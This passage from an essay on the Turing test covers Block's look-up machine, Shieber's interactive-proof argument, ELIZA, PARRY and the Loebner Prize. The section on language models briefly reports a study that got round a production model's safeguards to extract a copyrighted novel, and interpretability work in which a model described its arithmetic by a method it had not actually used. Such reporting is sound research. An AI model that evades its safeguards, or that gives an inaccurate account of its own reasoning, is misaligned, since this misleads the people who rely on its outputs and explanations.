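1. A typist can press only so many keys in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. The programmers list everything the judge could type as an opening message, and write one sensible reply to each. To keep the replies consistent, they write what a particular character, Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
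3. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, including nonsense, and again write one reply to each. They go on until every branch fills the hour.
4. During the test, the machine finds the judge's message on the current branch, types the stored reply and waits for the next message.

Block gives some sample entries for the table in a later chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where the aunt is called Bubbles. If the judge writes "Explain general relativity", she might tell him to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge types a string of alternating x's and y's, she might say that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points out that the table also needs a time for every character, because an aunt who divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she said hello would be recognizable as a machine.

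The argument is then short:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour.
2. So, on the improved definition, it is intelligent.
3. It is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity to converse sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.
5. Something else with the same capacity could be intelligent, and the difference between the two would lie in how they produce their replies. So internal processing matters.

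The third step rests on intuition. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and in the later chapter he compared it to a jukebox. He did not derive this verdict from a theory of intelligence and thought he didn't need one. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, he argued, you could reject the definition without having a better one. He suggested that the machine lacks "richness" of processing, which might have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he wished he could say more.

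Block was also more suspicious of intuitions than most people who rely on them. He had argued against a rival theory by describing a robot run by an army of tiny people, which he expected readers to agree had no mind. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's brain, the molecules around you would look just as mindless. Block accepted that such reactions are easy to manipulate, and concluded that we should find out where an intuition comes from before we trust it. He attributed his verdict on the look-up machine to the extreme simplicity of what it does.

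### Doubts about the toaster

Block supported the verdict with a more familiar case. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with the white pieces on one board and the black on the other. You think he is a genius until you learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Block's colleague Georges Rey said the story was true. Shieber gives a conversational version, a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at the same time and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges find their witness perfectly human. Once we know how the trick works, we give neither Jones nor the program any credit.

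Unlike the look-up machine, the fakes in these cases fail when the test changes slightly. Jones would lose if he faced only one grandmaster, Shieber's program would have nothing to say to a single judge, and a student with a stolen answer sheet is helpless when the examiner changes the questions. In ordinary life we care about a hidden trick largely because it means the performance will fail elsewhere, but the look-up machine's performance lasts the whole hour. We may be judging it by a rule we learned from narrow fakes, much as Turing thought that people judge all machines by the few crude ones they have seen.

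Block could answer that the cases share something else, which is that the performer never works out the answer. If someone could recite a correct proof of any theorem you named without having worked out any of the proofs, you would be amazed, but you might still hesitate to say that he understood mathematics. This defence of Block's verdict seems right to me.

 It still rests on a reaction to a made-up case, though, and other people have reacted differently.

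McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the look-up machine might be intelligent. Suppose somebody writes an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind that is as intelligent as she is. Programmers often speed up a program by working things out in advance, for example by replacing a loop that runs three times with three copies of the instruction. Because the test lasts only an hour, a long series of such changes could turn the model into the look-up machine, a vast list of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that", without altering any of its replies. McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent.

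The lack of a sharp boundary proves little, since a man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald. Another difficulty is that something has to work out each answer before a program can store it, so filling the table means running the model of Aunt Bertha through every possible conversation. If the model thinks, it did its thinking then, and the finished table only plays back the results. McDermott himself disqualifies a table that actors wrote by acting out every conversation, because it would only transmit the actors' minds. It is hard to see why a table written by a thinking program should qualify.

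His point about how we picture the machine is more persuasive. We imagine a clerk running a finger down a list, but the clerk's ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole machine is intelligent, just as the ignorance of the man in Searle's room doesn't settle whether the whole room understands. He calculates that the machine would need only about six kilobytes to keep track of its place in the conversation, so the part we picture is a tiny fraction of the whole machine.

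Another reply accepts that the look-up machine is not intelligent but disputes how much this matters. Block wrote that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If so, a judge who sensed a mind behind the words was right, and was mistaken only about whose mind it was. Critics sometimes credit every computer's intelligence to its programmers, but Block thought that a machine that learned and solved problems would have its own intelligence, as children do although their parents produced them. When the look-up machine makes a pun, however, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

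McDermott illustrates the point by imagining an actor who answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, which everybody would call cheating. He then imagines a huge troupe of actors who record replies to every message the judge could send next, so that they are always one message ahead. That is still cheating, and it seems to remain cheating if they work two messages ahead, or fifty. Block himself compared the machine to a two-way radio, though he noted that the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions and the programmers never do.

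If this reply succeeds, there is intelligence behind the look-up machine's good conversation. That defends the claim that every good conversation has a mind somewhere behind it, but not the Turing test, which is supposed to tell us about the machine. Block also imagined the same table coming into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, and thought the machine would be just as unintelligent. This removes the mind behind the words, but only by supposing an extremely unlikely coincidence.

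In 2005 the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepted that the machine lacks intelligence, but held that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process. If he is right, the fifth step of Block's argument fails, and a behaviourist can agree with Block about the machine. Several features of its behaviour might support Ben-Yami's view. The programmers finished before the test, so the machine cannot know last night's football score. It would give the same replies to every judge who typed the same words, and after an hour it would have no replies left.

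Block had answers to most of this. He argued that ignorance of the news isn't stupidity, and that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe. People also run out of conversation, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. If the judge tells the machine the score, it will reply sensibly and appear to remember the score later, because the programmers wrote that branch too. Block also extended the machine to a robot. He argued that our senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so a table could in principle cover everything the robot might see and hear. Ben-Yami's reply is therefore stronger against the typed, hour-long machine than against the robot, whose behaviour would show such gaps only when its table ran out.

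### How large the table would be

Block made a rough estimate of the machine's size. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences. If 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and an hour's test contains a hundred sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations.

McDermott counted more carefully. He limited the judge to 500 characters per message, which on an ordinary keyboard still allows about 10<sup>989</sup> messages. He then restricted the judge to the 10,000 commonest English words, with a little punctuation and a few invented words, which reduced the number to about 10<sup>367</sup>. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>185</sup> of the smallest volumes that physicists can make sense of, so the replies to the judge's opening message would already not fit. For roughly fifty exchanges he put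 the whole tree at about 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes. (Fifty full messages would give 10<sup>18,350</sup>, but the difference hardly matters.)

Suppose the judge types only 400 characters in the whole conversation, about eighty words. English is predictable, and Claude Shannon estimated that each new character carries about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. On that estimate, the judge can type about 2<sup>400</sup> different sequences, roughly 10<sup>120</sup>, and the table needs a reply for each. Every ten extra characters make the table about a thousand times larger. The machine's own messages add no branches, because it has only one reply at each point.

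None of this troubled Block, because he was attacking a definition, which a merely conceivable machine can refute. He also suggested that the machine might be physically possible, since matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, and creatures the size of electrons might keep the records for us.

Block also made a more practical suggestion. Real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a few stored trees and some programming tricks. McDermott objects that a machine with enough tricks to shrink the table to a practical size is no longer a look-up machine. If a judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks for the name, an exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every possible name, whereas an ordinary program stores the name and fetches it when needed. Even this very simple trick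 is a rudimentary form of memory, and we can't assume that a machine built with many such tricks would be as stupid as a toaster.

Daniel Dennett had objected to the machine's size in 1978, in response to a draft of Block's paper. He proposed adding to the definition a requirement that a system produce its replies without an exponential explosion, in which each additional step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He was right about that, and a defender of the test who accepts Dennett's amendment has given up pure behaviourism.

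In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", Dennett defended the test differently. He attributed to Turing what he called the *quick-probe assumption*, that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. If so, a short conversation can reveal a great deal, just as a doctor can learn about all of a patient's blood from a few drops. The look-up machine shows that the assumption isn't a logical truth, but gives no reason to doubt that it holds for anything that could exist. The comparison with blood also suggests how the assumption might fail. A few drops are informative because blood is well mixed, but somebody could build a machine to do well only where judges usually probe, and a short conversation would then be a misleading sample of its abilities.

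### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber tried to show that the test itself can rule out a look-up machine. He borrowed from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by questioning a prover.

His example concerns two large networks of dots joined by lines. Peter claims that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other, but the networks are too big for Victoria to check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, scrambles its dots and asks Peter which network it came from. If the networks really differ, and Peter is as good at comparing them as he says, he will always be right. If they have the same pattern, the scrambled network gives him no clue, and he will be right only half the time. Someone guessing would have about a one in a million chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row. Victoria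 never sees an ordinary proof, but by repeating the test she can make her remaining doubt as small as she likes.

In a Turing test, the interrogator plays Victoria's part, and unpredictable questions do the work of the coin. Shieber's argument has three stages.

1. **From a sample to a capacity.** If you throw darts at random at a board and three-quarters of them land on red, the board is probably mostly red, and the more darts you throw the surer you can be. Shieber counts a machine as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. Give it *k* sequences chosen at random and require sensible responses to three-quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity succeeds is then less than e<sup>−k/16</sup>.
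2. **From a capacity to a limit on storage.** A machine that knew the questions in advance could store answers to those alone. But the first stage shows that it can handle at least half of all the possible sequences, including those that nobody tried. If it does this by memory, its table must be at least half as large as a complete one, and half of 10<sup>120</sup> is still hopelessly large.
3. **From storage to the length of the test.** Shieber assumes only that the machine is no bigger than the universe. He puts the universe's storage capacity at no more than 10<sup>200</sup> bits, which is deliberately generous. A table that size covers about 670 characters, or 140 words. Speaking at a normal rate, an interrogator would get through them in less than a minute.

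The error shrinks quickly as the number of tests grows. Shieber's formula puts it below about one in 500 after a hundred tests and below one in 10<sup>27</sup> after a thousand. (For three hundred he gives one in ten billion, but the formula yields about one in 140 million.) The estimate of the universe's capacity matters much less. A tighter physical limit of about 10<sup>120</sup> bits reduces the critical length to some 400 characters, as in the small case above. If the true figure were as high as 10<sup>1200</sup>, the test would need only about 800 words. Shieber adds that the tighter limit holds no matter how finely matter can be divided, so Block's electron-sized clerks could not avoid it.

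Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, took account of the speed of light. A bigger store holds more replies, but signals take longer to cross it, and replies must arrive during the conversation, so no memorizing machine could last more than about 27 seconds of ordinary speech. A machine with a radius of a mile, storing a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds, or about nineteen words. People type more slowly than they talk, so a typed test would take several times as long to reach the same number of words.

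These results offer near certainty rather than logical proof. Shieber grants that a look-up machine is conceivable and that passing the test is therefore not logically sufficient for intelligence. He concludes, "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too." If the only reason to doubt a machine's intelligence is that it might have memorized its replies, a thousand short conversations should remove that doubt as thoroughly as evidence can remove any doubt.

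The weak point is the assumption that questions are chosen at random. Interrogators ask common questions, such as where you live and what you did at the weekend, so the guarantee strictly covers only the kinds of conversation they tend to start. A machine with stored replies to popular questions, and not much else, could survive many games against unimaginative judges. Shieber notes that interrogators can use what they learned in earlier games to design harder questions, which lowers the chance of error, but only if they do so.

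### What a compact machine could still lack

Shieber's argument shows how to rule out look-up machines. To conclude that a machine that passes the test is intelligent, he also needs the premise that anything able to converse sensibly without a gigantic memory is intelligent. Searle's adding machine shows why that premise needs defending, since it uses a tiny fraction of the memory that a table of all the sums would take, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. A compact method is evidence that a machine is doing something more general than looking up answers, but what it is doing might not be thinking. Shieber says that he has only answered Block and that some other argument against the test might succeed.

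Block had already described compact machines that he suspected of lacking intelligence. One starts with the position and speed of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including the particles in your typing fingers. It would then type whatever you would have typed. Its memory does not explode as the conversation gets longer, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thought that when you do philosophy, this machine only calculates the paths of particles to mimic you.

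Another machine contains a description of your psychology. Block imagined a robot that looks like you, with a tiny person inside who speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese describing how your mind works. When somebody asks who your favourite philosopher is, the tiny person looks up the sound of the question, deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it, without understanding either the question or the answer.

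Block said he was only sketching an argument here, and in 2002 he told Shieber that the passage went too far. The intuition that the machine is unintelligent is weaker than it was for the look-up machine. Nothing in the look-up machine corresponds to working out a reply, whereas a complete simulation of a person's brain contains something corresponding to every step of that person's thinking. The example is also open to the objections to Searle's room, since the tiny person's ignorance does not show that the whole robot is ignorant. The look-up machine seems the most clearly unintelligent but could not exist, and it is less clear that the compact machines that might exist would be unintelligent. Critics of the test therefore need a better example than Block's to show that real machines could pass without thinking.

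### Are language models look-up machines?

Language models cannot be look-up machines in Block's sense, although many people now suspect that they are because they learned from an enormous amount of text and might simply be repeating it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at sixteen bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. If it were a table of conversations with a hundred bits for each reply, it would have room for only about the first 37 characters the judge typed, fewer than the 41 in "Could you tell me a joke about a dentist?"

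But they do memorize some text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of a few books, including the first Harry Potter novel, although the models they tested had not memorized most books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got round Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and had it reproduce nearly all of the same novel almost word for word.

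In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could retain them only by memorizing. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure also holds for larger models, Llama 3.1 70B could store about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 60 trillion bits at Shannon's rate of one bit per character. The model could therefore have memorized at most half of one per cent of its training text.

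When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized it until they reached capacity. After that, memorization of particular passages declined and the models began to generalize. The experiment parallels Shieber's argument that a shortage of storage forces a system to find a more general method. The result doesn't show whether that method amounts to thinking. It also doesn't rule out a model that has memorized replies to the most common questions and works out the rest. Most interrogators ask common questions, so memorized replies could play a much larger part in a five-minute game than in the model's abilities as a whole.

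As Block would have expected, researchers have to look inside a model to find out which replies it has memorized and which it works out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". A stored reply to the whole question would not have changed in this way, so the model was combining separate facts.

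The same researchers also found look-up inside the model. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to find the last digit, which relied on something like a memorized table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Block objected to a machine that had only a table. Containing one does not show that a system is unintelligent, since people who learned addition tables at school do something similar.

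Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method schools teach, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, but they had found a different method inside it. An interrogator therefore could not settle by asking whether a witness had worked out an answer or looked it up.

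## How far judges can be trusted, 1966 to 2014

The Turing test relies on human judges, whose accuracy can be checked by counting how often they mistake a machine for a person or a person for a machine. Experimenters began doing this in the 1970s, after a very simple program had given them reason to worry about how reliable judges were.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program replied to a user's typed remarks, usually in the manner of a psychotherapist who turns the patient's words into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it.

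1. The program reads the sentence from left to right, looking for keywords in a small dictionary, and finds "you". As it reads, it swaps "I" and "you", so it now holds "I are very helpful".
2. Each keyword has a list of patterns. The first pattern for "you" fits only sentences containing "I remind you of", so it fails.
3. The next pattern fits any sentence containing "I are". The program cuts the sentence up and keeps the last piece, "very helpful".
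4. The pattern comes with four stock openings. The program takes the first, adds the last piece and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It marks that opening as used. The next remark that fits the pattern will get "Does it please you to believe I am", and the fifth will get the first opening again.

The program's reply does not depend on what "helpful" means. If the user had typed "You are very purple", the program would have returned a question about what made the user think so.

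In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, a young woman says she is depressed, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. The reply comes from a rule that covers only four words, "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick". If she had typed "I am heartbroken", the program would have asked whether that was why she had come. At the end she types "Bullies". Because that word is not in its dictionary, the program turns to a queue of her earlier remarks containing "my" and asks whether this has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". This looks like the most perceptive reply in the conversation, although the program gave it because it found nothing in her input to respond to.

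Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats", you assume that the request has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, supplying the intelligence that the program lacked. People now call this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see understanding in a simple program that talks.

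Weizenbaum reported, without giving figures, that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". According to a story by the chatbot programmer Richard Wallace, reproduced by Seton Hill University, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of her conversations. Her anger is weak evidence that she believed the program understood her, since people also object when somebody reads their diary.

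None of this was a controlled test, because Weizenbaum's users had no hidden person to compare ELIZA with and had not been asked to try to expose it. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and that keeping a conversation going is not enough. ELIZA would have failed this test because it discarded nearly everything it received. If a user said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, it would not have asked about the contradiction.

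*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, calls it deeply ironic that Weizenbaum set out to study how people mistake a program like ELIZA for AI and ended up causing that confusion. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Lane, Hay and colleagues describe finding an original printout among Weizenbaum's papers and getting the program to run again.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

PARRY, a program by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, was meant to behave like a paranoid patient. It checked each remark for hostile intent. "You belong in a hospital" counted as an attempt to dominate, and a question about the patient's sex life counted as a humiliation. The program then raised or lowered its scores for fear, anger and mistrust, and used them to choose a prewritten reply. A more paranoid version also simulated delusions about the Mafia.

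Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, had eight psychiatrists interview PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Nobody told the psychiatrists beforehand that one of their patients was a program. A colleague corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached PARRY, which helped the program because a single typing error could throw it off.

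Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) includes the spoken comments of a psychiatrist who took a failure of the program PARRY for a symptom of the patient's illness. When he asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied that no one had any power over gangsters. He noticed that this was a non sequitur, and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. His overall rating for paranoia stayed at nine out of nine.

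Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, to 100 other psychiatrists, and this time asked which was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about machines, Colby and Hilf also put the question to 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both groups did about as well as chance. The samples were small, however, and the psychiatrists' result is compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to 66%.

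In a follow-up study, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) built a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a patient's, 34 identified them correctly, about as many as would be expected from guessing. Colby concluded that when a bad model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

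When Colby and Hilf asked for ratings instead of a verdict, the psychiatrists gave the random program an average of 4.9 for bizarreness, against 2.4 for the patients. They could see that something was odd, but had no way of knowing whether it came from a patient's illness or from a program.

The judges only read transcripts, and Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if expert judges did the interviewing. Yet the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones has found that people who read transcripts of Turing tests do about as well as the interrogators who conducted them. The difference is probably that Jones's readers saw interviews by someone trying to expose a machine, whereas the psychiatrists who questioned PARRY were trying to make a diagnosis and had no reason to ask the questions that would have exposed it.

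Weizenbaum mocked the idea by announcing a model of an autistic patient that did not respond at all and ran on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, set up an annual contest and promised $100,000 to the first program to pass a full Turing test. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, and Weizenbaum sat on it. Shieber, a referee that day, writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the committee knew no program had any chance in an unrestricted game, so it added two rules. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

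The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computers. Equipment trouble cut the human witnesses from four to two and each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven. Each judge ranked all eight witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

On average the judges ranked both people above all six programs. But five of the ten put the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, on the human side of the line. Three judges took one of the people, Cynthia Clay, for a machine, at least one of them because no human would know that much about Shakespeare. (The organizer, Robert Epstein, counted only two judges who mistook a person for a machine.)

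By Shieber's count, 69 of the 80 verdicts were right, or 86%. The other five programs fooled a judge only three times in fifty. The test therefore worked tolerably well on most of the programs, but it failed on Weintraub's because of the topic he chose.

PC Therapist's topic was "whimsical conversation". It used much the same tricks as ELIZA, repeating the judges' sentences with the pronouns swapped. When a judge asked for a joke to lift the clouds, it replied with a stock remark about the weather and a question about why the judge needed to say that. This would have sounded broken in a conversation about wine, but here it passed for whimsy. Colby's simulated paranoid patient, PARRY, had the same advantage. Shieber used the term "PARRY's finesse" for the strategy of giving a machine a character whose oddities excuse its mistakes.

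The judges could have seen through this if the rules had let them. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, or repeating a question several times, but the rules forbade both.

The referees also had trouble with the rules. They decided what counted as natural conversation by imagining a chat with a stranger on an aeroplane. You might ask a stranger whether Washington has a zoo, or whether the zoo has many marmosets, but probably not whether Washington has many marmosets. It was also unclear whether a question about marmosets in the zoo was still on the topic of Washington. Shieber thought the committee had confused a subject with a task. Talking freely about a subject such as finance is as hard as talking freely about anything else, whereas taking down a request to transfer money is a limited task that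 researchers can score.

Shieber mainly objected that such a contest rewards tricks. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everybody else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces little progress in flight. Epstein had said much the same about conversation after the 1991 contest. Shieber wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed" when Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

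Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that philosophers and scientists had discussed Turing's test for decades without anyone trying it. He had a point, because the contest revealed problems with judges and rules that forty years of argument had mostly missed. From 1995 the judges could ask anything they liked, and the programs did no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed every program entered in the last ten years of the twentieth century.

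### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the organizers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that they were talking to a human in five-minute conversations, and the organizers took Turing's forecast of 30% as the pass mark.

Goostman played a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute gaps in the program's knowledge to the boy's age and its misunderstandings to his English, just as they could attribute PARRY's mistakes to paranoia.

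The 33% figure was also weak evidence, because it came from ten of only thirty judges, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 53%. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that such results were not new. A program called Cleverbot had fooled more than half its judges in a small demonstration in 2011, and PC Therapist, which handed people's own sentences back to them, had fooled half in 1991. Anyone who accepts 30% as the pass mark, whatever the size of the trial, has to say that a machine passed the Turing test in 1991.

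### Better judges and longer games

By the mid-1990s many AI researchers were tired of the subject. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize", and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a conference talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful". Gonçalves (2025) summarizes Hayes and Ford's case in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. They read Turing's paper as the design for an experiment and found it poor, because the design kept changing and the version with a man and a woman tested whether a machine could pass for a woman rather than for a human being. They also thought the test circular, because nobody can define human conversational ability except as whatever passes the test.

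The PARRY experiment had already revealed a worse flaw in the design. A machine does well when the judges find no difference between it and a human, even if they find none because they are rushed, credulous or badly instructed. An experimenter can guard against this by including a machine that any competent judge should catch. If the judges miss it, the experimenter should ignore their verdicts on the other machines. Random PARRY served as this check by accident, and recent experimenters have used ELIZA for the same purpose.

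Gonçalves, who reads the test as a thought experiment, replies that the versions vary because Turing was answering critics. One of them, Jefferson, had imagined putting a mechanical turtle beside a real one and expected the real one to expose the fake. Turing's second witness corresponds to the real turtle. This may well explain why Turing varied the test, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to run it.

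The Stanford Encyclopedia's defence, that Turing's interrogator knows one witness is a machine, is more directly relevant to practice. It answers the objection from ELIZA, whose users were not looking for a machine, but not the one from PC Therapist. The judges there knew that at least two of the witnesses were programs, but they were not allowed to use that knowledge. Turing's interrogator therefore needs to suspect a machine and be free to question the witnesses accordingly.

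Longer games help judges because a program like ELIZA runs out of new replies. If it has four replies to a kind of remark, it has to repeat itself by the fifth such remark.

More games make the score more precise and also give judges a chance to learn. In 1991 people who knew ELIZA spotted the programs easily. Lecture notes from the University of Rochester suggest that other people did not because the public thinks of computers as literal-minded and so cannot imagine one being frivolous. Reading a few transcripts should correct that mistaken belief.

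Training can also make judges too suspicious. A judge who answers "machine" every time is never fooled by a program but is useless, and the people who suspected Clay already leaned that way. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted non-expert judges for this reason. In 1948 Turing had written that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain, so an expert might dismiss any machine, however good. (A related habit is now called the AI effect.) The remedy is to count both kinds of mistake, taking programs for people and people for programs, and to prefer judges who make few of either.

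### Machines built to pass

Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 Loebner winner, wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* quotes his view that the imitation game is inadequate because "it relies solely on the ability to fool people".

A pass is weaker evidence of intelligence when programmers set out to get one. If fifty people enter trick programs, each with a 2% chance of fooling a small panel by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, and newspapers will report on that one.

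A pass by such a machine can still be informative. Students may study for an examination only to pass it, but their results on a good examination are still some evidence of what they know, because the easiest way to pass is to learn the subject. A machine's purpose matters less as the test gets harder, but it matters a great deal in a seven-minute game on whimsical conversation.

Gonçalves goes further and argues that Turing excluded such machines altogether. His main evidence is a 1951 radio talk in which Turing discussed educating a machine. Turing said that one could easily arrange the machine's experiences so that it grew into a structure chosen in advance, but that this would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Gonçalves also cites the 1950 paper, where Turing expected a machine that had learned from teaching to make human mistakes without special coaching.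 He concludes that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Otherwise, he says, the interrogator would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before every experiment.

Turing's 1951 remark was only about rigged teaching. He objected that the teacher, not the machine, would deserve the credit for the result. That objection applies to ELIZA, because Weizenbaum wrote its sympathy into the script. But Turing also wrote in 1950 that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator, so he can hardly have thought that all preparation for the game was cheating.

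The rule would also change the test. An interrogator who sees only typed answers can't find out how the machine produced them, so somebody else would have to inspect its history before the game began. Defenders could accept this, as Moor accepted that discovering a hidden operator would cancel a pass, but they would then have to give up the idea that conversation alone is enough.

### Questions that only a human life could answer

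While most critics were saying that the test was too easy, Robert French argued that it was too hard. In an article in the journal *Mind* in 1990, he pointed out that people carry a huge web of associations below the level of conscious thought, and that they get it from growing up with a human body in a human culture. An interrogator could use it like this:

1. Before the game, the interrogator asks a large number of people to rate odd suggestions from 0 to 10. How good is "Flugblogs" as a name for a new breakfast cereal? How good are dry leaves as a hiding place, or pens as weapons?
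2. The interrogator puts the same questions to both witnesses.
3. The person's ratings will mostly fall near the averages. A machine that never jumped into a pile of leaves will get many of them wrong.
4. So only something that had experienced the world as we do could pass.

French objected that the test would reject every non-human kind of intelligence. He imagined islanders who know no flying animals except seagulls and who judge whether something can fly by whether it looks exactly like a seagull on radar, a test that aeroplanes and bats would fail.

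French's interrogator is a far better judge than those of 1991, who had only their hunches, because the interrogator compares answers with figures collected in advance. Individual people differ, so one strange rating proves little, and the interrogator would need to ask enough questions for the differences to average out.

The weak step is the third, French's assumption that a machine could not pick up these associations without living a human life. People often write about leaves, weapons and breakfast cereal, and their writing contains much of what they associate with these things. Gonçalves counts it as a discovery that a machine can master language from patterns of use alone. A machine trained on enough text may therefore rate "Flugblogs" as a terrible name for a cereal without having lived a human life.

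## Whether intelligence depends on how people respond, from 1948 to now

Anyone who counts a judge's mistakes assumes that there is something to be wrong about. Judges can be wrong about whether a witness is a machine, but if Turing was right in 1948, it is less clear that they can be wrong in the same way about whether it is intelligent. In the last section of his report that year, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan in it, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has found out the rules it follows. Turing then described a chess game with hidden opponents as an experiment "on these lines".

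In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot concludes that for Turing our response is part of the concept of intelligence. She rejects two other readings of this passage. The first is that Turing meant only that every judgement needs somebody to make it, but that is true of judgements about anything, and he wrote as if intelligence were special. The second, held by the philosopher Peter Millican and Gonçalves, is that he was warning against prejudice. Proudfoot replies that a machine does well in the imitation game precisely when the interrogator imagines intelligence in it, so Turing can hardly have thought that this reaction misleads us.

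The passage leaves some doubt about whether Turing thought intelligence depends on how people respond, since "temptation" and "imagine" are words people use about mistakes. The word "emotional" doesn't settle the question either, because, as Proudfoot (2014) points out in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, Turing also dismissed some objections to thinking machines as "purely emotional", meaning that no argument would move the people who held them. But in the same report he wrote that the idea of intelligence is "itself emotional rather than mathematical", which is hard to read as a complaint about anybody's prejudice. The idea that intelligence depends on people's responses is worth considering whether or not Turing held it, because it would explain why nobody has managed to remove intuition from this debate.

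### Red things and thinking things

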